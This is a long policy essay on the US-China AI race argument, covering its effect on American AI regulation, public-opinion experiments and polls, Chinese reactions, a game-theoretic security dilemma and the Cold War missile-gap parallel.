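The same difficulty affects every attempt to measure the argument's influence. Companies dislike the cost of rules, Republicans often oppose regulation in general, and Congress has failed for years to pass even narrow rules for technology companies, including on subjects where nobody was talking about a race. China is one reason among several, and an especially useful one to mention because it lets a company present its own convenience as a national interest. Supporters of some rules may also never have proposed them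 because they expected opponents to bring up China. A study of public disputes would miss those rules and so understate the argument's effect.

Rivalry with China has also led to restrictions on American companies. Export controls bar chipmakers from selling some of their best products to one of their largest markets. Chhabra told senators that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He also said that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms from restricted countries such as China. These measures are meant to keep technology from a rival, and they don't make a model safer for its users. But a company that must protect its models from Chinese spies has to control who can copy them, which also makes it harder for criminals to steal them. Proposals for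 security standards and testing can win support in Washington on these grounds when a general appeal to safety would not.

Parts of Trump's own coalition also support safety rules. Days before the canceled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of Trump's movement asked him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute this to distrust of Silicon Valley. These conservatives see the companies asking for freedom to beat China as part of the problem.

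Quotations played almost no part in the four disputes. OpenAI came closest to using one in its March 2025 proposals, which asked for relief from state AI laws and loosely paraphrased the 2030 goal in China's 2017 plan. Senator Budd cited the same goal when he praised Cruz's waiver bill. Otherwise, the main opponents of the rules just said that China would gain, so checking the accuracy of old quotations would not have weakened their case.

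### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously accept a form of the race argument. They think the United States must stay ahead so that it can slow down when it matters. A developer with a rival close behind has to release a model quickly or lose its position. With a comfortable lead, it could stop for several months to study a dangerous model and still be ahead when it resumed.

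Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in his 2024 essay, which also warned, as quoted by Transformer, that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He thought a lead of a year or two would give the United States room to get safety right during the most dangerous period, while a lead of a month or two would leave almost none. He therefore saw better security at American laboratories as a safety measure, because the lead would disappear as soon as a rival stole the model.

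Amodei's version of the argument relies on chip restrictions. In January 2026, he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or substantially slowing AI was untenable, since authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. But he thought democracies could gain a buffer of time by denying those countries advanced chips, and could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. By September he wanted to slow down, and he claimed that a coordinated approach would allow this "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He therefore asked Washington in his September essay not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, as Stan noted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Anthropic similarly argues, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies have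 a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering it.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But Mahmood put China's best models about seven months behind America's, so the United States would lose its present lead if it slowed down for a year and China did not. To stay ahead, it would have to increase its lead first, for example through tighter chip controls, or persuade China to slow down too. Increasing the lead takes time and may not work, and persuading China depends on cooperation from the rival the policy is meant to beat.

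Political leaders have also shown little sign of wanting to use a lead to slow down. Trump said in May that America was "leading everybody" and treated this as a reason to avoid even a voluntary review. In September he again said America was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way. When DeepSeek released its strong model in January 2025, Sacks treated the narrow lead as a reason for fewer rules. By this reasoning, no lead of any size would justify slowing down.

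The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that the German program was far from success, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the work continued at full speed. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan, but it shows that a project can easily continue after the race that justified it has ended.

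Private companies have a somewhat better record, by their own account. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. The leaders of three competing American companies also said in September that they favored slowing down, while their country was ahead. This is evidence that people who hold a lead may be willing to give up some of it if their competitors do the same. But a company risks little by saying publicly that it favors slowing down when the government has already ruled out forcing anyone to do so.

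It is also unclear what the lead must consist of. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not automatically bring military superiority, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it might not remain under American control. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, by contrast, agrees with Trump that winning is what counts.

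The claim that a lead improves safety would be easier to believe if a government said in advance how large a lead it needed and which test results would make it use some of that lead to slow down. Developers could then plan for a delay, and outsiders could check whether the government kept its word.

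## Does mention of a rival change what the public supports?

In most recent polls, large majorities of Americans want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, although many of the same people want the United States to stay ahead. Officials who oppose AI rules for fear of China therefore can't easily claim that voters asked them to. The few experiments on whether hearing about a rival changes these views have produced mixed results, and no known experiment has tested a genuine quotation from Putin or Xi.

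### How a framing experiment works

An ordinary poll can show that people who worry about China want fewer rules on AI, but not that the worry is the reason. Both opinions might come from being a Republican, for example. In a framing experiment, researchers divide participants into groups at random, vary what each group reads, and ask everyone the same policy questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar in party, age and everything else, apart from chance differences. If 60% of the people who read nothing support a testing law, but only 50% of those who read a text about China do, the text probably lowered support by about ten points.

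### The arms race experiment of 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an experiment of this kind with 2,000 American adults, whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed in June 2018. All of them first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more, while the other three groups each read an additional text:

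- The nationalist text reported that some American military and technology leaders wanted more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by an American security official, who wrote that China had "assembled the basic components required for winning the AI arms race" and called its effort a "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The war-risk text warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk's tweet about a third world war.
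- The common-humanity text gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also hoped that researchers could "create AI for the good of the world".

Participants then rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other called for cooperation with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

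| Group | People | Agreed with more military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 51% |

The nationalist text had no detectable effect on either answer. Only the war-risk text did, reducing support for military investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe's chapter on the experiment, reports a 27% reduction. That seems to be a share of the control group's average score, which was only about 0.6 on a scale from -2 to 2, so the actual drop was less than 0.2 points. The share who disagreed with the investment rose from 14% to 20%.

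The experiment is weak evidence that the race argument fails to persuade people. The control group had also read about an arms race with China, so every group answered with a rival in mind. With only about 500 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference of several points. The participants also answered questions about military spending and cooperation, not about safety rules. The nationalist text quoted an American on China rather than a Chinese official.

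### Larger shifts in later studies

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a much larger shift by asking the same people twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for allowing rapid development rose to 33%.

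This poll is the best evidence that the race argument can move public opinion on AI rules. But it had no control group, so some of the change may have come from asking the same question twice with a warning in between. People can guess which answer the pollster is looking for, and some will give it. The true effect is probably smaller than the 14 points measured. Even after the warning, more people wanted limits on AI than wanted faster development.

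Better-designed experiments exist for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. *AI on the Battlefield?* describes one with 2,500 Americans, in which learning that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons increased support for the technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier found much the same. "All of a sudden those morals qualms go away," he told an audience at Colgate University, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

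Public support may not depend much on who the enemy is. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and found no significant difference in support for the weapons. Fear of being the only country without a weapon may persuade people more than hostility to a particular country does. But someone can accept a weapon because other countries have it and still want companies to test a chatbot before release.

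### Safety against innovation in seven countries

A conjoint experiment measures preferences without presenting an argument. Participants choose between packages whose features researchers vary at random, and the choices show how much each feature matters to them. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

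Each participant compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". It was written by either governments or technology firms and applied nationally or internationally.

On average, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and other proposals about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. These averages include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, about 43% of all pairs, so people must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time when the aims differed. They preferred government rules to private ones, and international rules to national ones, by only about three points each.

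The preference for safety was clear in every country except China. Chinese participants leaned the same way, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If they had no real preference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Even so, general support for regulating AI was higher in China than in most of the other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on technology-driven growth.

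The average preference for international rules is misleading when applied to the AI race, because an agreement to slow down would depend most on China and the United States, where international rules were least popular. Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so the support came from the other five countries.

None of the proposals in the study mentioned a rival, so the results don't show whether people would still support safety after hearing the race argument. The questions about warfare come closest to testing this, because participants first read that AI could bring advantages on the battlefield as well as risks. They still preferred safety about as strongly as they did for AI in the workplace.

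### Polls that attach a cost to safety

Some American pollsters have asked directly whether people would accept slower AI development, or even losing the lead, in return for safety. Gallup ran a 2025 survey on speed with the Special Competitive Studies Project (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Eric Schmidt founded the project after chairing the NSCAI, and it has no obvious reason to want support for slower development. Change Research named China in its poll (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*), while Fox News offered respondents a simpler choice (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Politico asked about slowing down in a poll published in September 2026 (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

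| Source | Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup, 2025, U.S. adults | Keep safety rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI quickly "even if it means reducing rules" | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Swartz | Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if this potentially cedes the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
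| Balara | Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | "Protecting public interests" or "promoting innovation" | 80% for protection, 19% for innovation |
| Goddard | Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk from AI | Split |

The Politico result is the least favorable to safety, which is surprising because 63% of the same respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Many people apparently support rules that might lose the country its lead but hesitate to slow down on purpose. Trump's voters were especially likely to put the lead first, though some may have been following his position rather than responding to China. The polls used different samples and questions, so they can't show that opinion changed between April and September.

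A question's wording can greatly affect public support even when it doesn't mention a rival. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Fifty-seven percent wanted to ban local data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so its choice of questions should be treated with caution, but Fox News and Gallup found majorities just as large.

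Many Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated their concern about China leading in the same range. Gallup found that 79% wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries and 80% wanted to keep safety rules, so at least 59% must have wanted both. RAND did not ask people to choose between leadership and safety, so its result doesn't contradict the polls that did.

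AI leadership seems to matter less to people when they compare it with other goals. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

Americans are also more worried about their country's position than Trump's talk of "leading everybody" suggests. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% think China is more advanced in AI and 12% think the United States is. The rest think the two are about equal or aren't sure. A warning that rules could let China take the lead may have little effect on people who think China already leads.

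### What the surveys leave out

People in an experiment read a few sentences once and answer immediately, whereas in ordinary life they hear the race argument for years, often along with replies to it. Researchers therefore don't know whether the effects last or whether repetition strengthens them. Most Americans have heard the argument before they take part. In the Gallup survey, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. An experiment can measure the effect of one more mention, but not how much the argument has already changed opinion.

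The choices are also hypothetical. Someone can tell a pollster that safety is worth a delay without having to give up a useful product or live with a Chinese lead. People who prefer rules also may not vote on that basis.

Officials may respond to the argument differently from voters. They read intelligence reports, meet lobbyists and worry about being blamed for a defeat. Samm Sacks was talking about Washington when she told Transformer how much the word "China" could achieve. Only 16% of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI, yet the White House has kept pressing for preemption. Lundgren and Tallberg found that participants with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than others. Officials tend to have similar backgrounds, but the study did not sample them, so it can't show how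 they would react to a warning about China.

### How to test a quotation

An experiment could divide participants into four groups. The first would read a neutral description of a proposed law on testing AI models before release. The second would also read, with no source, that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. The third would read the same claim with a quotation from China's 2017 plan about becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". The fourth would read the quotation together with the plan's call for China to have its first AI laws by 2025. Everyone would then say whether they supported the testing law, more federal money for AI research, and an agreed slowdown.

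Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of mentioning a rival, comparing the second and third would show what a quotation adds to an attributed intention, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether the missing context matters. To detect a difference of five points reliably, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, roughly three times as many as Zhang and Dafoe had. They could ask the same questions again a month later to see whether any effect lasted. They could also repeat the experiment with congressional staff, who would be harder to recruit but are closer to the decisions.

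## Can quoting a rival bring about the race it describes?

Chinese officials can read what American politicians say about winning in AI, and they may respond by speeding up their own work. If they do, the race argument helps create the race it describes. In theory this can happen when each country would rather be careful as long as the other is. There is little direct evidence that American statements have changed Chinese policy, though China has clearly retaliated against American actions such as chip controls.

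### How Chinese speakers use American statements

Trump's AI Action Plan opens with a declaration of a race for "global dominance". It came out in July 2025, while Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails, according to Transformer.

This is the most direct evidence that an American statement has hurt the cause of AI safety in China, but it is a secondhand remark from one unnamed participant. The participant may also have found it convenient to blame Washington for a failure to persuade Beijing. China did keep adding rules, such as an October 2025 amendment to its Cybersecurity Law that covers AI ethics and risk monitoring. Still, the remark is believable, because an American who proposes a testing rule has to explain why it won't help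 China, and a Chinese official who proposes one probably has to explain the same about America.

Speakers in China can find even better material in an earlier American statement. On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the US government restricted chip sales to China. Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Sullivan's speech set the stage for two years of measures against Chinese companies.

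Quoting Sullivan as evidence of American aims is fairer than quoting Putin as evidence of Chinese ones. Sullivan was describing his own government's policy, the rest of the passage makes the same point, and the government acted on it almost at once. But a Chinese speaker would go too far in concluding that Washington wanted to stop China from developing at all.

Chinese officials have made roughly that claim without quoting anyone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that in July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony" and maliciously obstructing other countries' progress. Zhang was attributing an intention to that country, and not naming it makes the accusation even harder to check. Putin's 2023 complaint about a foreign monopoly in AI was not based on an American statement either. Americans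 seldom present Russia as a serious competitor in AI, so Russians have less to quote.

China's Foreign Ministry usually responds to American talk of an AI race by rejecting the idea. On June 5, 2026, its spokesperson Mao Ning said that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). In August, another spokesperson, Lin Jian, responded to a draft State Department letter seen by Reuters. The draft told 35 countries to "choose deliberately" and warned that joining China's AI framework would probably exclude them from the American-led one. Lin said that each country had the right to choose its partners, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). Such answers are weak evidence that China isn't competing, because they help it look open and make the United States look domineering to countries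 that both want as partners.

People without a government post can be blunter. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026)). Gao may have been answering the first line of the Action Plan, which also uses the word "dominance". An American could quote Gao as proof that China intends to win, without mentioning that he was objecting to another country's dominance. People have used Putin's remark in much the same way.

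### The *Global Times* on the slowdown debate

The *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the *People's Daily*, collected American statements during the September 2026 debate on slowing AI. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins, and Speaker Mike Johnson's warning about losing America's edge. Chen also mentioned that both men accepted some guardrails. Most Americans who quote Putin give less context. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that the American preoccupation with containing China risked pushing safety aside, which is much the same argument that American critics of the race argument make.

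Amodei's views were reported with less context. Chen reported that Amodei wanted any slowdown to preserve America's lead. Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) described his essay as "geared toward safeguarding the US lead". That is accurate for part of the essay, but neither article mentioned that Amodei also wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Chinese readers might have doubted that he meant it, but without that information they would have had no reason to think he was offering China anything.

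The experts Qi interviewed went further, saying that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who opposed a moratorium shared the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." If Ma is right, nothing an American says could reassure China, because a call for speed is an attempt to win and a call for restraint is a trick. Another expert, Zhou Mi, complained that Americans always assume other countries will do to them what Americans would do to others. Ma made a similar assumption about Americans. The words "They each see the other as the problem" complete the headline of an Associated Press report from the same week, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

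Qi also cited American evidence of China's progress, including a Stanford finding that the gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk to 2.7 percent. Americans similarly like to quote Xi on China's weaknesses.

Nobody in these articles asked China to drop its own rules, so they are not a Chinese copy of the race argument. Ma said China was developing AI and governing it at the same time. The American statements served mainly to discredit Washington. The *Global Times* publishes its English edition for foreigners, so the articles are poor evidence of what Chinese officials tell one another.

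Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sees Beijing as having sacrificed regulation much as Washington has. The main example is China's July 2023 rules on generative AI. Regulators dropped the draft's requirements that companies obtain licenses in advance and guarantee that their models' output was true, but kept security assessments and political controls on content. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers, which suggests that such arguments circulate in China. But Abiri concedes that the evidence is circumstantial, because Beijing does not deliberate in public. A wish to help companies in a slowing economy would explain the softer rules just as well, and Abiri does not report that anyone defended them by quoting an American.

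### A worked example of the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can produce a race between two countries even if neither wants to dominate the other. A simple game shows how a quotation could start such a race.

Suppose countries A and B must each choose whether to race on AI or be careful, which means testing models thoroughly and accepting a slower pace. The table shows the payoffs to A, where higher numbers are better.

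| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 1 |

A does best when both are careful, because it gets the benefits of AI with little risk of disaster. If A races alone, it gains a lead but builds more dangerous systems. If both race, they face the same danger and neither gets ahead. The worst outcome for A is to be careful alone, because it loses the lead and is still exposed to whatever B builds in a hurry.

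A doesn't know what B will do. Let p be the probability that B races. Being careful is worth 4(1 − p) to A on average, since A gets 4 if B is careful and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. The two are equal when p is 0.5, so A should be careful if p is lower and race if it is higher.

| Chance that B races | Value of being careful | Value of racing | Better choice for A |
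|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | Careful |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Equal |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Race |

Suppose that A's leaders think p is 0.3. A witness quotes B's president as saying that the leader in AI will rule the world, and A's leaders raise their estimate to 0.6. A starts to race, although B has done nothing new. B sees this and becomes almost certain that A will go on racing, so it races too. Each country now gets 1 instead of 4, and the witness can point out that B is racing, just as the quotation suggested.

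This can happen even if the quotation is accurate. If B's president really was announcing a race, A was right to raise its estimate. The worst case is when B would have stayed careful and the quotation misrepresents it, because both sides then lose three points over a misunderstanding.

If A gets 5 instead of 3 for racing alone, A will race with or without the quotation. Racing is then worth 5 − 4p and being careful is still worth 4 − 4p, so racing is better by one point whatever B does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to race even though both would be better off if neither did.

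A quotation can also be irrelevant because A has little to fear from losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. If A scores 2 instead of 0 for being careful alone, and still scores 3 for racing alone, then being careful is one point better whatever the rival does.

In the original table, a rise in p from 0.3 to 0.6 changes A's decision only if the payoff for racing alone is between 2.5 and about 3.6. With a lower payoff, A stays careful even at 0.6, and with a higher one, it already races at 0.3. Quotations can therefore matter a great deal, but only to countries that are fairly close to indifferent between racing and staying careful.

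### Which version fits AI?

The answer depends mostly on what a country would gain by racing alone. People who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others will think that gain is very large. It will seem much smaller to those who expect a hastily built superintelligence to escape its makers' control, because the country that won the race would be harmed too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that some scholars consider the contest a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, like the first game above, both sides do best by holding back if they can trust each other. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They concede that it may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think a country can influence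 its opponent's choice through deterrence and cooperation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing AGI with nuclear war. A state considering a nuclear first strike has to fear retaliation. If it has a 90% chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first, and retaliation is the only drawback, it should strike only for a prize worth at least a ninth of the damage retaliation would do. If that damage doubles, the minimum prize doubles too. In the paper's model of AGI, by contrast, the rival carries on even if the state waits, so the state faces the same global disaster either way and has no reason to wait, however severe that disaster would be.

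The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that waiting has no effect on the rival, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. In the game above, this assumption means setting p at or near 1, where racing is the better choice even with the original payoffs.

The game also has only one round. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which had a clear finish, but an article in Lawfare points out that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. If the contest goes on for years, restraint can be the better choice even when racing alone is worth 5. A country that races while its rival is careful gains one extra point that year. If the rival then races every year in response, the country gets three points a year less than if both had stayed careful. The prospect of that loss deters racing only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single round brings permanent victory.

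Leaders act on the payoffs as they see them. Trump dismissed the warnings about AI and treats winning as all that counts. He seems to think the best outcome is to race while China does not, so a quotation from Xi could hardly change his choice. Amodei, by contrast, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to The Cairo Review. In September 2026 he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal to slow down was what to do if China did not, according to Qi. He would like to be careful if China will be too, so evidence about China's intentions matters a great deal to him. Misleading quotations may therefore do the most harm among people who already take the dangers of AI seriously.

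Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. Schmidt and Wang had each urged the government to spend more to compete with China.

Ordinary commercial AI is probably closest to the case in which racing is always the best choice, since a better product earns money whatever China does. Superintelligence fits the first game better if its developers could lose control of it and if leaders on both sides believe this, which is doubtful.

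### The missile gap

The best-known case of a rival's boasts helping to justify an arms build-up is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then exaggerated his country's arsenal. He said the country was turning out missiles like sausages, and in November 1959 he claimed that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. He hoped to deter an American attack and gain diplomatic leverage without paying for a large force.

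American intelligence agencies had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and had to guess at the rest. In February 1960 they estimated that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs ready to launch by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in that year's presidential campaign, which he narrowly won. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he would not reveal the secret photographs that supported him.

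New spy satellites led the agencies to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers by September 1961. The Soviets in fact had four ICBMs when the United States had dozens, as Obsolete recounts.

The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titans, and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. Khrushchev tried to catch up in 1962 by secretly placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which nearly led to war. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built ICBMs so quickly that it overtook the American total around 1970. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, acknowledged that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

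Khrushchev's boasts therefore probably made the Soviet Union less safe. He wanted the United States to be cautious, but his claims helped Americans who wanted more missiles. Americans could quote him accurately and in context and still be wrong about Soviet missiles, so they needed photographs, rather than checks of the quotations, to expose the mistake.

Soviet boasts only partly explain the American missile build-up. Sputnik was a real achievement, and Eisenhower had approved the main American missile programs before Kennedy took office. The Air Force, which gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength, also stood to receive many of the new missiles. Self-interest and an honest fear of surprise attack both contributed to this threat inflation, in which people presented a foreign danger as greater than the available evidence supported.

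### Where the comparison fails

Khrushchev exaggerated his country's strength, whereas Xi has told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in AI. The competition is also real this time. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so China is unlikely to prove far weaker than feared, as the Soviet Union did when it turned out to have only four missiles.

A closer parallel came in November 2024, when OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the United States faced a "compute gap," according to Obsolete. The name recalls the missile gap, and the available evidence again suggests that the United States was ahead, since the estimate Feith gave the Senate put Huawei's output at a tiny fraction of America's.

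AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are often imprecise. But anyone can download and test many of China's best models, whereas Americans could not test Soviet missiles. Americans therefore know much more about the models China has released than about any it has kept back.

Missiles have no commercial market, so without a Soviet threat the United States would have had little reason to build a thousand of them. Companies would build large AI models even if China had none, because customers pay for them. The race argument can lead companies to build faster or under fewer rules, but AI spending today depends on it much less than missile spending did.

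AI also differs from nuclear missiles in that there may be no point at which a country has enough. Once each superpower could survive an attack and still destroy the other, more missiles added little, and in 1972 they agreed to stop adding ICBM launchers. A country that is ahead in AI can always hope to move further ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model that combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and an advantage for whoever finishes first. This model suits AI better than a simple comparison with missiles.

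Finally, if superintelligence could escape human control, winning the race to build it would be more dangerous than winning the missile race was, because a larger arsenal did not make missiles more likely to act on their own. This danger is a reason for more restraint than the superpowers showed in the 1960s, but it will influence only leaders who believe it is real.

### Is the AI race a self-fulfilling prophecy?

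Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh completed *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), an early warning about race talk, in November 2017, two months after Putin's open lesson. They examined the risks of both the talk and an actual race, including less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage countries to work together. But they accepted that the talk reflected real changes, because research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced its ambition to lead.

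Rendall and colleagues make a more definite prediction. They think China is not visibly racing to superintelligence now but "may feel compelled to do so" if the American story of a race takes hold. The United States would then have provoked a race that it might lose, or that might lead to nuclear war or to AI beyond anyone's control.

They give no example of a Chinese decision that American talk caused, so this remains a prediction. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which they argue makes a preventive war less likely. But if Chinese leaders do dismiss it, American promises to reach it first will not alarm them much, which weakens the prediction.

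Triolo thinks the prophecy has already come true. In The Cairo Review, he describes an arms race to AGI driven by each side's fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage, and he suggests that believing a rival is ahead may matter more than whether it is. He worries that Beijing might act against Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced AI chips, if it thought American companies were close to AGI. His evidence that China is racing is mainly DeepSeek's models and Huawei's efforts to build a domestic chip industry. Both show that China is competing hard, but one would also expect them from a country that had lost access to American chips and wanted AI for its economy.

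The essays that the Bennett School of Public Policy published in June 2026 contain a stronger claim, that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. This is hard to test. If China speeds up, believers in the race will say they were right, and critics will say the believers caused it. Deciding between these explanations would require Chinese documents written for officials before and after an important American statement, with the later ones giving the statement as a reason for a change. The timing of AI Plus helps little, because the State Council issued it a month after the Action Plan but must have begun drafting it much earlier.

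Skeptics reply that rivals respond to capabilities and actions more than to words, and the chip dispute supports them. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes how China limited exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, after the United States restricted chip exports. By May 2025 China had also restricted rare earths, according to Triolo. The American controls would have given China good reason to retaliate even if Sullivan had never given a speech. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of controls and countermeasures a "snowball effect".

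Americans have behaved similarly. Senator Schumer spoke of a "Sputnik moment" after DeepSeek released a powerful model, not after a Chinese leader made a threat. A working AGI would be more convincing than any quotation. The essayist Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, argues that an American AGI would itself set off a race, because other countries would then know that it was possible.

But words can change how a rival interprets an action. Washington could have presented the chip controls as a narrow measure against military uses, and a Chinese official might have half believed it. After hearing that the aim was as large a lead as possible, the official would have had good reason to expect more controls. Statements of purpose may matter more for AI than they did for missiles, because the same data center can serve a hospital or an army. They also come before the rival has finished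 building. A government that waits until then may be years too late, so it has to plan around what the rival says it will do.

China's 2017 AI plan may be an example. The Obama White House published a national strategy for AI research in October 2016. Nine months later, China's State Council published its own plan, citing foreign AI strategies along with domestic reasons, and Americans have quoted that plan ever since. The State Council's open acknowledgment of foreign influence is better evidence than a remark at a meeting in Shanghai.

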